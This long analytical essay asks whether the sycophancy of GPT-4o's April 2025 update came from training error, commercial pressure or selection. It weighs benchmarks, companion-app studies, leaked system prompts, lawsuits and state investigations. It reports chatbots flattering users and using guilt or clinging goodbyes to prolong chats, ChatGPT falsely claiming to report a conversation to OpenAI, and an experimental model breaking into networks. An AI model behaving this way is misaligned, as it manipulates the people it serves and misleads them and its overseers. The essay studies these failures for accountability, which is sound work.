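In a 2019 addendum, Collier accepts that rival explanations don't always exclude one another. It is therefore better to test a narrow claim, such as that usage influenced the GPT-4o launch, than to ask which explanation is true. The effects of several clues can be multiplied only if the clues are independent. Three independent clues that each multiply the odds of a claim by 1.5 together multiply them by about 3.4, but three news stories based on the same leak count as one clue.

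### Whether the errors all point the same way

A shopkeeper who gives the wrong change by accident should shortchange himself about as often as his customers. The same reasoning seems to apply to chatbot errors. If each error were equally likely to raise or lower usage, all eight errors in a set of eight would raise it in only 1 of 256 cases (½⁸). If each error had an 80% chance of raising usage, the same result would occur in about 17% of cases. That result would therefore be about 43 times as likely with an 80% chance as with an even one.

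Selective reporting can remove nearly all of that evidence. Suppose journalists are nine times as likely to write about an error that raises usage, because a chatbot that flatters people makes a better story than one that is a little curt. If half of all errors raise usage, 90% of the reported ones will, and the chance that all eight reported errors do is 43%. If 80% of all errors raise usage, that chance is 80%. The likelihood ratio therefore falls from 43 to 1 to less than 2 to 1.

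A critic who collects examples to support a suspicion skews the sample just as the journalists do. Critics can avoid this by choosing the list of flaws before considering whether each would raise or lower usage, for example by including every flaw that a company acknowledges over a fixed period. Someone who doesn't know the purpose of the exercise should then judge each flaw's likely effect on usage.

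OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* help with such a list. Of the flaws OpenAI acknowledged there or elsewhere between April 2025 and March 2026, GPT-4o's flattery and a habit of ending replies with teasers probably raised usage. Two others probably lowered it. Users found GPT-5 too formal, and in January 2026 OpenAI accidentally shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time on its "Extended" setting. OpenAI also withdrew a version of its o4-mini model in June 2025 after monitoring tools flagged more of its content, but it's unclear whether that flaw would raise or lower usage. The list is short and incomplete, but OpenAI's mistakes don't seem to always increase usage.

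Even an honest list with far more errors that raise usage than lower it would not prove intent. Suppose a company makes equal numbers of both kinds of error, and its A/B tests catch 80% of those that lower usage but only 20% of those that raise it. Then 80% of the errors that reach the public will raise usage, although nobody wanted any of them. This is a simple example of the selection account. Preference training can also skew honest errors toward raising usage, because it sometimes rewards agreement.

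The test is almost useless for the GPT-4o update, which was a single error. Altman said "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, which makes two errors in the same direction, but some of the later update's flattery probably carried over from the earlier one, so they aren't independent.

### Comparing developers and products

If the pursuit of usage causes flattery, products that depend more on usage should flatter more. Open-weight models are a natural comparison because anyone can download one and chat with it on their own computer, which earns the developer nothing directly.

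The widest recent comparison is *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 26 models on 969 opening messages. About a third were real messages to ChatGPT, and the rest were rewritten from real ones. The study checked the replies against nine rules, including rules against unsolicited praise, going along with questionable claims, and using hooks to prolong a conversation. Other rules cover different faults, such as failing to make clear that the chatbot is an AI, so the totals below measure more than sycophancy.

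| Model | Share of checks failed |
|---|---|
| Grok-4.7 (September 2026) | 13.8% |
| GPT-6-Astra (September 2026) | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 27.2% |
| Claude-Opus-5.5 (September 2026) | 28.6% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash (September 2026) | about 34% |
| GPT-4o | about 40% |
| DeepSeek and Qwen open-weight models | around 60% |
| Grok-3 (early 2025) | 67.3% |

The open-weight models do worst and the leading subscription products do best, which is roughly the opposite of what a simple commercial explanation would suggest. But open-weight developers have commercial motives too, since DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes Qwen, run their own chatbots. Their models may also have picked up habits from commercial models whose answers they trained on. The gap most likely exists because the leading companies have put more work into removing these faults.

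Grok's results support that explanation. xAI's models went from the highest failure rate to the lowest in 19 months, and Grok-4.7 had the lowest rates of any model for both flattery and engagement hooks. xAI surely still wanted people to use Grok during that time. The messages became public in May 2026, so xAI could have trained on them, but Grok-4.7 also did best on 229 longer conversations that Huang and colleagues had kept private.

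These percentages overstate how often the models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers chose messages that had made at least one model fail. They also decided which checks to run based on the failures of three models, including GPT-4o, which makes GPT-4o's rate look worse. They tested the models without a system prompt, so the results may differ from what people see in the apps.

Conlon and Schwardmann measured something narrower, the balance of arguments for and against what the user was already inclined to do. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, averaged together, leaned towards the user more strongly than about three quarters of the 102 other models, though they were not far from the middle. All the models leaned this way, so outsiders cannot tell from the lean alone which companies wanted it.

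In spring 2026, Anthropic reported sycophantic behaviour in 9% of real conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, according to an extract that Willison posted. The rate was 25% when they asked about relationships and 38% when they asked about spirituality. Anthropic also reports that its newer model, Opus 4.7, had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 in advice on relationships. Outsiders can't repeat this study because they don't have the conversations. Under the rules Huang and colleagues used, which cover much more than sycophancy, Anthropic's Opus models improved only slightly between February and September.

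*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is an older benchmark, useful mainly as history. It tested 14 models from 2023 and 2024 with 660 prompts written to provoke manipulative behaviour. VentureBeat reported that GPT-4o had the lowest rate of sycophancy, but the paper puts its rate at 16%, slightly above the average of 13%. Claude 3 Opus had the lowest rate, 1%, and the open-weight Mistral 7B the highest, 32%. GPT-4o was therefore neither unusually free of sycophancy on this benchmark, as the news report seemed to suggest, nor unusually prone to it.

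An outsider could send the same messages through free and paid accounts at one company, then have someone grade the replies for flattery without knowing which account each came from. Using a single company would remove many of the differences that exist between developers. If the company used flattery to turn free users into subscribers, or to show them more advertisements, the free product might flatter more.

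But the two groups often get different models. In July 2026, OpenAI gave its new GPT-5.6 Sol only to people on eligible paid plans. Larger models tend to break fewer of the rules in EUDAIMONIA (among the Qwen3 models, the rate fell from 65.1% at 4 billion parameters to 54.9% at 32 billion), so a smaller, cheaper model could flatter free users more without anyone intending it. The comparison works only when both accounts run the same model. In the nearest public figures, which come from OpenAI, GPT-5 reduced sycophancy slightly more for paying users than for free ones. Without the starting rates, outsiders can't tell which group had more of it.

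For GPT-4o, these comparisons slightly weaken the case that commercial pressure caused its sycophancy. The model was about as sycophantic as expected for a chatbot of its period, and some models with less commercial interest behind them were more sycophantic. But hardly any of this evidence concerns the April 2025 version, which was available for only a few days.

### Hooks and goodbyes

Flattery is weak evidence of a company's motive, because training on users' approval tends to produce some of it whatever the motive. Behaviour that keeps people in a conversation without pleasing or helping them is stronger evidence, since training on approval is unlikely to have rewarded it.

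The clearest examples come from companion apps, which sell friendship or romance with a chatbot. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied how companions respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with a companion and then announcing that it was leaving, 200 times on each of six apps. Two people judged whether the companion's last reply was manipulative. Some companions tried to make the user feel guilty, some hinted at a secret, and some wrote as though they were physically holding the user back.

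| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five is 37.4%. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, which is legally required to consider more than profit. It sold no premium extras at the time of the study. De Freitas and colleagues had predicted that Flourish would behave better, and they take the result as support for their view that a company's aims affect how its chatbot behaves.

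They then tested whether the tactics work. In one experiment, 1,161 people chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. Those who received an ordinary farewell stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 further messages. Those whose chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Even "I exist solely for you, remember?" followed by a plea to stay kept people for 42 seconds.

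People stayed out of curiosity or wrote back in anger, and enjoyment did not explain any of these increases. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, three quarters of participants repeated that they wanted to leave.

If such behaviour appeared in a general-purpose chatbot, a reward for longer conversations would explain it much better than too much weight on thumbs-up clicks. But in a further experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the same tactics made people more inclined to abandon the app. A company that cared about return visits might therefore want to remove them, so their absence from ChatGPT shows little about whether OpenAI was pursuing daily use.

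Imitation is another possible cause. For PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a chatbot playing a jealous lover may cling to the user because that is how the character is written. The five apps' rates also don't closely match what is known of their makers' aims. Chai's researchers had openly trained chatbots to increase engagement, yet Chai had the lowest rate of the five. The contrast with Flourish is suggestive, but Flourish is only one app.

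Chat logs from very heavy chatbot users show why a company that rewarded long conversations might end up with clingy chatbots. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) found that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also tended to run longer after the chatbot had misrepresented itself as sentient. These are correlations, and people who are already attached to a chatbot would probably stay longer anyway.

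DarkBench's "user retention" category records whether a chatbot tries to become the user's friend, not whether it uses such hooks. GPT-4o did so in 84% of the tests and the open-weight Llama 3 70B in 97%, against an average of 77%. This friendliness may bring people back, but many people also like it, so, like flattery, it is weak evidence of a company's motive.

ChatGPT had a milder hook, which OpenAI called "teaser-style phrasing". On 16 March 2026, the company announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced such phrasing, and gave "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…" as examples. This partly vindicates users who had complained about replies ending with an offer to do more. A teaser withholds something the chatbot could have told the user, so it lengthens the conversation without improving the answer.

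The release note doesn't explain where the teasers came from. They may have been an innocent side effect of training. Less than two weeks before the note, OpenAI had announced that the same model would produce fewer "unnecessary dead ends" and interrupt the flow of conversation less. That may refer mainly to refusals, but a model trained to avoid dead ends could plausibly learn to leave every reply open. OpenAI made the correction about a month after it began testing advertisements, when longer conversations had become more valuable to it. A company interested only in prolonging conversations would have had good reason to keep the teasers, unless it had found that they were driving people away.

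The relevant evidence for the April 2025 update is the tone team's reported complaint that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going. This slightly favours commercial pressure as the explanation, because training on approval doesn't obviously produce that habit. But the complaint reached the public through an anonymous source, and no outsider measured the behaviour before OpenAI withdrew the model. An attempt to make the chatbot sound curious and natural could also have caused the behaviour.

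### What the system prompt reveals

A company can change a system prompt in minutes, and determined users can often get a chatbot to reveal it. Outsiders can then compare the versions from before and after a fix to see what the company thought would help.

The old GPT-4o prompt that Willison posted included instructions to adapt to the user's tone and respond with "genuine curiosity". The replacement included instructions to be direct and to engage "warmly yet honestly". Neither passage contains an instruction to praise people or keep them talking, although "genuine curiosity" could lead the model to ask follow-up questions.

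The text a company deletes from a prompt is not necessarily the cause of a flaw, because changing the prompt can offset a fault in the model's training. Willison, a careful observer who had the right documents, blamed the deleted line about matching the user's vibe, but OpenAI later ruled it out as the cause.

Running an experiment is more reliable than comparing the prompts' wording. Anyone with API access to the model can send it the same messages under the old and new prompts, and have someone grade the replies without knowing which prompt produced them. About 300 messages under each prompt would usually be enough to detect a fall in flattery from 30% to 20%. If the rate hardly changes, the fault probably lies elsewhere. An outsider can also delete one line of the prompt at a time to test each line's effect. The experiment needs the faulty model as well as its prompt, so for GPT-4o it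 had to be run within a few days.

An instruction in a system prompt to discourage users from leaving would be strong evidence of an engagement motive. Vaguer wording, such as xAI's instruction to Grok to "keep it engaging", is much weaker evidence. Not finding such an instruction is little evidence against the motive, since a company can teach the same behaviour in training without mentioning it in the prompt.

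Later prompts can also show whether a company has changed its mind. In January 2026 OpenAI updated the prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant to make the model "more conversational" and better at adapting its tone to the context. This resembles part of the old GPT-4o prompt, though adapting to the context differs from copying the user. Less than three weeks later, another update made the model's replies "more measured and grounded in tone". OpenAI seems to have been looking for a tone that people would like without returning to flattery, which would fit any of the three accounts.

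OpenAI summarised the January change in its release notes. Willison has urged the company to publish the prompts themselves, as Anthropic does. Outsiders would then not have to rely on leaks. Based on the two leaked passages, the GPT-4o prompt is very slight evidence in OpenAI's favour.

### Whether the company gave up usage to fix the flaw

A company loses little by removing flattery that nobody misses. If it removes the flattery knowing that usage will fall by enough to matter, that is much better evidence that it didn't want the flaw.

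The rollback of April 2025 is a poor test of whether OpenAI would accept losing users to reduce sycophancy, because the public outcry had already given the company a reason to withdraw HH. The launch of GPT-5 that August is also weak evidence. The new model was much less sycophantic, but nothing in the public record suggests that OpenAI expected to lose users by launching it. Companies generally expect a new flagship model to be popular, and the complaints about GPT-5's colder manner seem to have surprised OpenAI.

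OpenAI's actions after it learned the consequences are more informative, because it brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers within days while acknowledging a danger to some users. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* reports that Altman wrote on 10 August that a small percentage of users could not keep a clear line between reality and fiction, and that the company did not want its AI to reinforce delusions in fragile people.

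OpenAI then made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier". The announcement, preserved in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, promised small touches such as "Good question" and "Great start". OpenAI said that these were not flattery and that internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy". Futurism pointed out that the company hadn't explained how praising what users type differs from sycophancy. The person who started the thread complained that "Great question!" was now appearing in replies where it hadn't before.

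The distinction is defensible, because calling a question good is usually harmless, while telling someone that a bad plan is brilliant can do great harm. But praise that a chatbot gives regardless of the question is sometimes inaccurate, and OpenAI added it because users had found the previous version too formal. It was trying to recover some of GPT-4o's appeal without its dangerous flattery. A company that wanted both to fix the flaw and to keep its users would do this, but so would one that had learned to flatter less conspicuously. Outsiders can't rule out the second explanation without the results of the internal tests.

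In October 2025, OpenAI added a section to its Model Spec that discourages language likely to isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the chatbot. If its models follow this rule, OpenAI gives up one way of bringing lonely people back. Around the same time, however, managers were reportedly setting a goal to increase daily use.

OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o on 13 February 2026 does not settle the matter, because so few people still used the model that the company had little to lose. OpenAI also retired several other models from ChatGPT that day, including GPT-5, whose coldness had caused the complaints. This looks more like a clear-out of old models than a sacrifice to protect people from flattery. The retirement applied only to ChatGPT, so outside developers could still use GPT-4o in their own products.

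This evidence is mixed. OpenAI kept working to reduce sycophancy after learning that some people would miss it, which counts against the idea that it wanted flattery above all. But each time users objected strongly, it restored some of the warmth, and it removed GPT-4o only when few people were using it.

Replacing GPT-4o may also have hurt OpenAI's business less than the protests suggested. In an experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, participants who didn't know which model they had were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot again after using GPT-5.2 than after using GPT-4o. They also found GPT-5.2 slightly more useful and enjoyable. The tasks were mostly economic decisions, so the result can't be extended to people who had come to treat GPT-4o as a friend. But if most users prefer the newer models anyway, a company can drop a flattering one without losing much business,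 and its willingness to do so is weak evidence about its motives.

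## Internal records, and how courts and regulators obtain them

OpenAI's files could contain answers to many questions that outsiders can't resolve, such as who approved HH and what those people had read beforehand. The company has no general duty to publish these files, but since August 2025 bereaved families, users and state governments have begun legal actions that could force it to hand some of them over.

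### What the files would have to contain

Six kinds of record would help to separate the three accounts, depending on what is in them.

| Record | Favours training error if | Favours commercial pressure if | Favours selection without intent if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch memo | It recommends HH for its abilities and treats the testers' doubts as a matter of taste | It gives the rise in daily return as a reason to accept the flattery | It ranks candidates by return rate and approval without discussing tone |
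| A/B dashboard | HH brought back no more people than the other candidates | HH brought back more people, and managers knew that it flattered them | HH brought back more people, and nobody had measured flattery |
| Reward weights, with the engineers' reasons | They raised the thumbs weight because a thumbs-down marked bad answers | They raised it because people who clicked thumbs-up came back more often | They kept whichever weight had produced the last A/B winner |
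| Ablation runs | There were none before launch, and later ones surprised the engineers | Runs before launch linked the thumbs signal to both flattery and usage | There were none before launch, and later ones show that removing the flattery lowers return rate |
| Team goals and bonuses | Managers' pay depended mainly on accuracy and safety | Managers' pay depended on daily use, and they discussed what HH would add | Goals rewarded daily use, but nobody connected them with tone |
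| Replies to worried testers | Managers looked for a fault and didn't find one | Managers agreed that HH flattered people but cared more about usage | Managers said that test results outweighed impressions |

OpenAI has already admitted to something like the last entry in the table, since it says it followed good test results over its testers' doubts. The replies would show whether the testers used the word "flattery" and whether anyone answered with a usage figure. They may reveal more than the launch memo, because people write less carefully in a chat with a colleague than in a memo for executives.

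A growth goal is weak evidence on its own, but it is stronger if the launch would have gone a long way towards meeting the goal. If a team has to raise daily use by 5% in a quarter and a candidate model raises it by 1% in testing, releasing that model would achieve a fifth of the goal. An investigator would also want to know whose bonuses depended on meeting the goal.

Records of the candidate models that OpenAI rejected could be just as useful. If managers rejected a version that was equally capable but flattered users less because fewer users returned to it, a training error would no longer explain the launch. The records would also show whether the candidates differed enough in flattery for the choice to matter.

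Documents are least helpful for proving the selection account, because it predicts that nobody discussed flattery at all. Finding no such discussion supports the account only if the search covered the right people and channels.

### The private suits

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. They allege wrongful death, product liability and negligence (Carrier Management, 2025). They accuse the company of releasing GPT-4o despite concerns about flattery and safety.

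OpenAI denies responsibility. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports the company's argument that Adam broke its terms of use and worked around its safety filters, and that ChatGPT directed him to sources of support more than 100 times. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". OpenAI also says the family quoted his chats selectively. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* reports that the company gave the court the full transcripts under seal. The public therefore can't check either side's version.

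Allan Brooks, a Canadian who founded a recruiting business, is suing OpenAI because ChatGPT convinced him over three weeks in May 2025 that he had made a revolutionary discovery in mathematics. In the Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint*, his lawyers say that he spent more than 300 hours on ChatGPT in 21 days and asked it for a reality check more than 50 times. They call the harm "neither an accident nor a coincidence" and allege that OpenAI designed the flattery to keep users "engaged and coming back for more".

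The lawyers quote Brooks's transcripts at length, which is good evidence of what the chatbot did, but they cite no internal record to support their allegation about why it did so. In one suggestive exchange, ChatGPT urged Brooks to buy a subscription because "the upgrade will remove friction". That looks like a sales tactic, but a model trained on huge amounts of advertising might write such a line without anyone at OpenAI asking for it. The company's training examples and instructions on subscriptions could show whether anyone did.

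The lawyers also treat ChatGPT's later apology to Brooks as a sign that OpenAI knew what was happening to him. This is poor evidence, because a chatbot's statements about itself don't reveal what its maker knew. The lawyers themselves say ChatGPT falsely told Brooks that it was reporting the conversation to OpenAI.

Neither case is directly about HH, because Adam Raine died about two weeks before OpenAI released it and Brooks's crisis began after OpenAI withdrew it. The Raine family will mainly want records about earlier versions of GPT-4o, and Brooks will want records about the version OpenAI restored, which was reportedly sycophantic too. Records about HH would still help Brooks, because they would show what OpenAI had learned about flattery just before his conversations began.

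In the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy joined twelve cases, including Raine and Brooks, into Coordination Proceeding No. 5431. This puts them under one judge for discovery, when each side must give the other relevant documents. The lawyers who asked for coordination expected terabytes of data and many witnesses to question under oath. OpenAI supported the request, while Adam's father and another plaintiff, First County Bank, objected.

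The order also paused all twelve cases until a coordination judge took over. In the meantime it barred discovery motions, so the plaintiffs couldn't ask the court to make OpenAI produce documents it was withholding. But it required both sides to keep negotiating over requests they had already made.

Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that by October 2026 the group representing Brooks had filed four more suits and expected them to join the proceeding. Coordination could help the public as well as the plaintiffs, because a document that matters in one case can be used in the others. But courts usually let companies mark such documents confidential, and the public sees them only if a lawyer attaches them to a public filing or shows them at trial.

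A separate federal case may reach that stage sooner. It concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case or put it on hold for the California cases.

### What state investigators have demanded

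State attorneys general can demand a company's documents before they sue it. In December 2025, 42 of them wrote to more than a dozen technology companies asking for stronger safeguards against sycophantic and delusional replies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). OpenAI received a subpoena from New York's attorney general on 12 June 2026. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* attributes the subpoena to 42 states.

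The subpoena covers both the model's tendency towards flattery and how OpenAI maintains engagement and encourages continued use, according to Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*, which relies on a Wall Street Journal report. It also covers advertising, health data and the treatment of minors and older people. Miller (2026) reports in *US state AGs' probe into ChatGPT adds to growing legal pressure* that the states want internal documents. OpenAI told Bloomberg Law that it was cooperating (*OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026).

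This is the most promising attempt so far to get the records in the table, because the investigators don't have to show that flattery injured a particular person. But the public may not see what they obtain, since investigators normally keep such material confidential unless they use it in a lawsuit.

OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public could lead to a little more disclosure. eWeek notes that a company must disclose investigations of this size in its prospectus. US rules also require a large company's prospectus to explain how it pays its top executives, including what their bonuses depend on. That wouldn't cover the managers who ran the A/B tests, but it would show whether daily use affected top executives' pay.

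Records can disappear before anyone asks for them. In August 2026, 15 state attorneys general (2026) wrote to Altman after an experimental OpenAI model broke into several computer networks. The Iowa Attorney General (2026), who led the group, said the group wanted the company to preserve all potentially relevant documents. The letter was about that incident, so it doesn't show that messages about HH still exist. The earlier lawsuits may offer more assurance, because a company that is being sued has to keep relevant evidence.

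### What Florida's complaint rests on

Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI on 1 June 2026, eleven days before the subpoena. It accuses the company of unfair and deceptive practices and wants to hold Altman personally liable. In the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), the state claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and makes every other allegation "upon information and belief", meaning that it believes the allegation but doesn't know it first-hand.

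The evidence behind the allegations that matter here varies a great deal.

| Florida's allegation | What it cites |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o's replies became "overly supportive but disingenuous" | OpenAI's own post of April 2025 |
| ChatGPT tells users "yes" about ten times as often as "no" | A Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations |
| ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91% | An analysis by Adler, as a magazine reported it |
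| OpenAI rushed the safety tests for GPT-4o's first release in 2024 | Press reports quoting employees |
| OpenAI's leaders put money first | Emails, private notes and testimony, mostly through press reports |
| Flattery "was designed to manipulate users into deeper and deeper conversations" | Nothing |
| ChatGPT prolongs conversations on purpose | Nothing |

Florida offers good evidence of how the model behaved but none of why it behaved that way. A high ratio of "yes" to "no" doesn't show the cause, because "yes" is the right answer to many of the questions people ask. Florida also calls sycophancy a "feature" that OpenAI rolled out in 2025, which assumes that the behavior was intended, the point in dispute.

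Its evidence about haste is stronger but concerns an earlier launch. The employees were describing May 2024, when OpenAI reportedly cut months of testing to a week so that it could release GPT-4o a day before Google announced a rival. That suggests the company was willing to let competition override caution, but it isn't evidence about the people who approved HH a year later.

A different lawsuit, in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission, brought out even the private notes of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In 2017 he had asked himself, "Financially what will take me to $1B?" The notes show that a founder wanted to become rich, but not that he wanted ChatGPT to flatter people.

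Readers who learn of the complaint secondhand can easily miss these distinctions. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* states as fact that sycophancy "was a designed feature of GPT-4o". This is Florida's allegation, and the complaint contains no document to support it.

### The eight suits of October 2026

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states share lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. They also cite the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement and dependence.

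According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states support their case with OpenAI's admissions about a security incident, whistleblowers' warnings, how easily users can get around some safeguards, and the age ratings OpenAI gave its app. Much of this evidence was already public. It bears mainly on whether OpenAI's safety claims were true, and a state could win on that question without learning why HH flattered people.

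OpenAI says that it has built strong protections for young people and wants rules "that apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It told Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information or productivity, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that ChatGPT is like social media. But the average could still be that low if a small number of teenagers spent most of the day on it, as Brooks did as an adult.

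With Florida's, nine state cases are now going ahead in parallel, and a judge in any of them could order OpenAI to produce records.

| Action | Latest reported position |
|---|---|
| Raine | Joined to the coordinated proceeding in February 2026; OpenAI denies responsibility |
| Brooks | Joined to the coordinated proceeding in February 2026 |
| Coordinated proceeding No. 5431 | Still taking in new cases in October 2026 |
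| Federal suit over a murder and suicide | Judge refused to dismiss or pause it in April 2026 |
| Florida's suit | Filed 1 June 2026; pending in October |
| Multistate subpoena | Served 12 June 2026; OpenAI says it is cooperating |
| Eight state suits | Filed 14 October 2026 |

### The precedent of Meta

Meta's internal records reached the public over several years, partly through an insider and partly through lawsuits. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave thousands of pages to the authorities and the Wall Street Journal. In one memo from 2020, an employee wrote that Mark Zuckerberg would not launch a change that would reduce the spread of harmful posts on Facebook if it also significantly reduced "meaningful social interactions", the company's measure of comments, reshares and similar activity.

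Later lawsuits revealed a 2015 email in which Zuckerberg listed a 12% increase in the time people spent as one of the company's goals. They also revealed files describing a study in which people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project and says it did so because the method was flawed.

The 2015 email proves that Meta wanted people to spend more time on its products, which hardly anyone doubted. The 2020 memo is much more damaging because it links a specific decision to a specific usage measure and shows that the person deciding knew about the harm. No comparable OpenAI record about HH has become public. OpenAI's October 2025 goal of 5% more daily users resembles Zuckerberg's 12% target, and it also shows only that the company wanted to grow.

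The states claimed that Meta had deliberately designed its products to be addictive, and their case got far towards a ruling on intent. Both sides asked the judge to decide the case without a trial, and the judge mostly refused both, according to Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial*. So the states had enough evidence to go to trial, but not enough to win without one. The jury was to be advisory, so the judge would have had the final word.

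In August 2026 Meta ended that trial with a settlement that resolved claims from nearly every state. It agreed to pay $18 billion and to strengthen protections for children. A company can settle for a large sum while expecting to win, so the size of the payment isn't a confession. To use invented figures, if Meta had thought it had a 30% chance of losing $60 billion, its expected loss would have been $18 billion. The trial ended without a judgment on the states' claim about deliberate design.

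The same could happen with OpenAI. A company facing a damaging document has good reason to settle before a lawyer can read it out in court, and the plaintiffs, who need compensation more than an explanation, have good reason to accept. Any new information about HH is therefore likely to emerge before a verdict, in court filings and pre-trial hearings.

### Where the law asks about motive

Most of the claims against OpenAI don't require proof that anyone wanted the model to flatter people.

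Deception claims depend on whether what a company told the public was true. OpenAI has promised that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. If internal goals showed that a team was doing so, the promise would be misleading, even if the team believed that longer conversations helped people. Fraud is harder to prove, because the company must have known that its statement was false or not cared whether it was true.

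Florida also bans unfair practices, including those that are "substantially injurious to consumers". An honest mistake can meet that description. The state can collect up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. A violation is wilful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, so carelessness can be enough.

A court deciding a negligence claim asks what a reasonably careful company would have done. OpenAI's admission that it had discussed sycophancy but had no launch test for it would help a plaintiff on this point, though she would still have to prove that the sycophancy caused her injury.

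A design-defect claim is about the product rather than the people who made it. In California, a plaintiff can show that the design was less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or that its risks outweighed its benefits. Under the second test, once she shows that the design caused her injury, the company must prove that the benefits outweighed the risks. Reward weights and ablation runs would then be central evidence. If retraining without the thumbs signal would have removed most of the flattery with few drawbacks, a safer design was available, and OpenAI's reasons for not choosing it don't matter.

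Companies object to this whole approach. Character.AI argued in a Florida case that its companion chatbot's words were protected speech and that product liability doesn't apply to a service (George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability*, 2026). The judge let most of that case continue. In a case over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

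Even if such defences eventually succeed, they may not keep the records private. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, notes that courts now tend to ask whether a particular feature works like an ordinary product component. A company can face extensive discovery into its design decisions, internal testing and risk assessments long before trial.

Motive matters most when a plaintiff asks for punitive damages. In California she needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes consciously disregarding other people's safety. She must also trace that conduct to someone senior. This gives plaintiffs' lawyers a financial reason to look for a message showing that an executive read the testers' warning and launched HH for the sake of usage. Without it they might never look, since they can win ordinary damages by proving much less.

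Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The technique must impair their ability to make an informed decision and cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. Because the effect is enough, a regulator doesn't have to prove that a company meant to distort anyone's behaviour. But a company that trained a flattering model by accident could argue that the flattery wasn't "purposefully" manipulative, and the regulator would also have to show that ordinary flattery impairs decisions badly enough for the ban to apply.

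The highest fine for breaking this ban is 7% of worldwide annual turnover or €35 million, whichever is greater. OpenAI projects revenue of $35 billion for 2026, and 7% of that would be about $2.5 billion.

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, regulates companies' conduct regardless of motive. As signed in October 2025, it requires companies to make clear that a companion chatbot is not human if users might think otherwise, to have a procedure for users who mention suicide, and to remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours. People injured by a violation can sue. Lawmakers removed a requirement in an earlier draft that companies take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from encouraging more engagement. The law as passed would have allowed a model as flattering as HH, provided its maker gave the reminders and had the procedure.

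### Employees as a source

Almost everything the public knows about HH beyond OpenAI's own posts came from employees who talked to reporters. An employee can explain what a document meant to the people who read it, which a lawyer reading terabytes of files may struggle to do. But insiders see only part of a decision, and they choose what to pass on. Haugen's papers were persuasive because other people could read the originals.

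The risks of speaking became more visible in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported that the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and of breaking its rules on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says that the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

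The public can't tell who is right without seeing the messages and the rules. The three wrote that they feared the company's communications about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If they are right, fewer testers will put their doubts in writing, so later investigators could have less evidence about flattery, even though the dispute wasn't about it. The attorneys general had asked OpenAI two months earlier not to punish anyone for protected whistleblowing.

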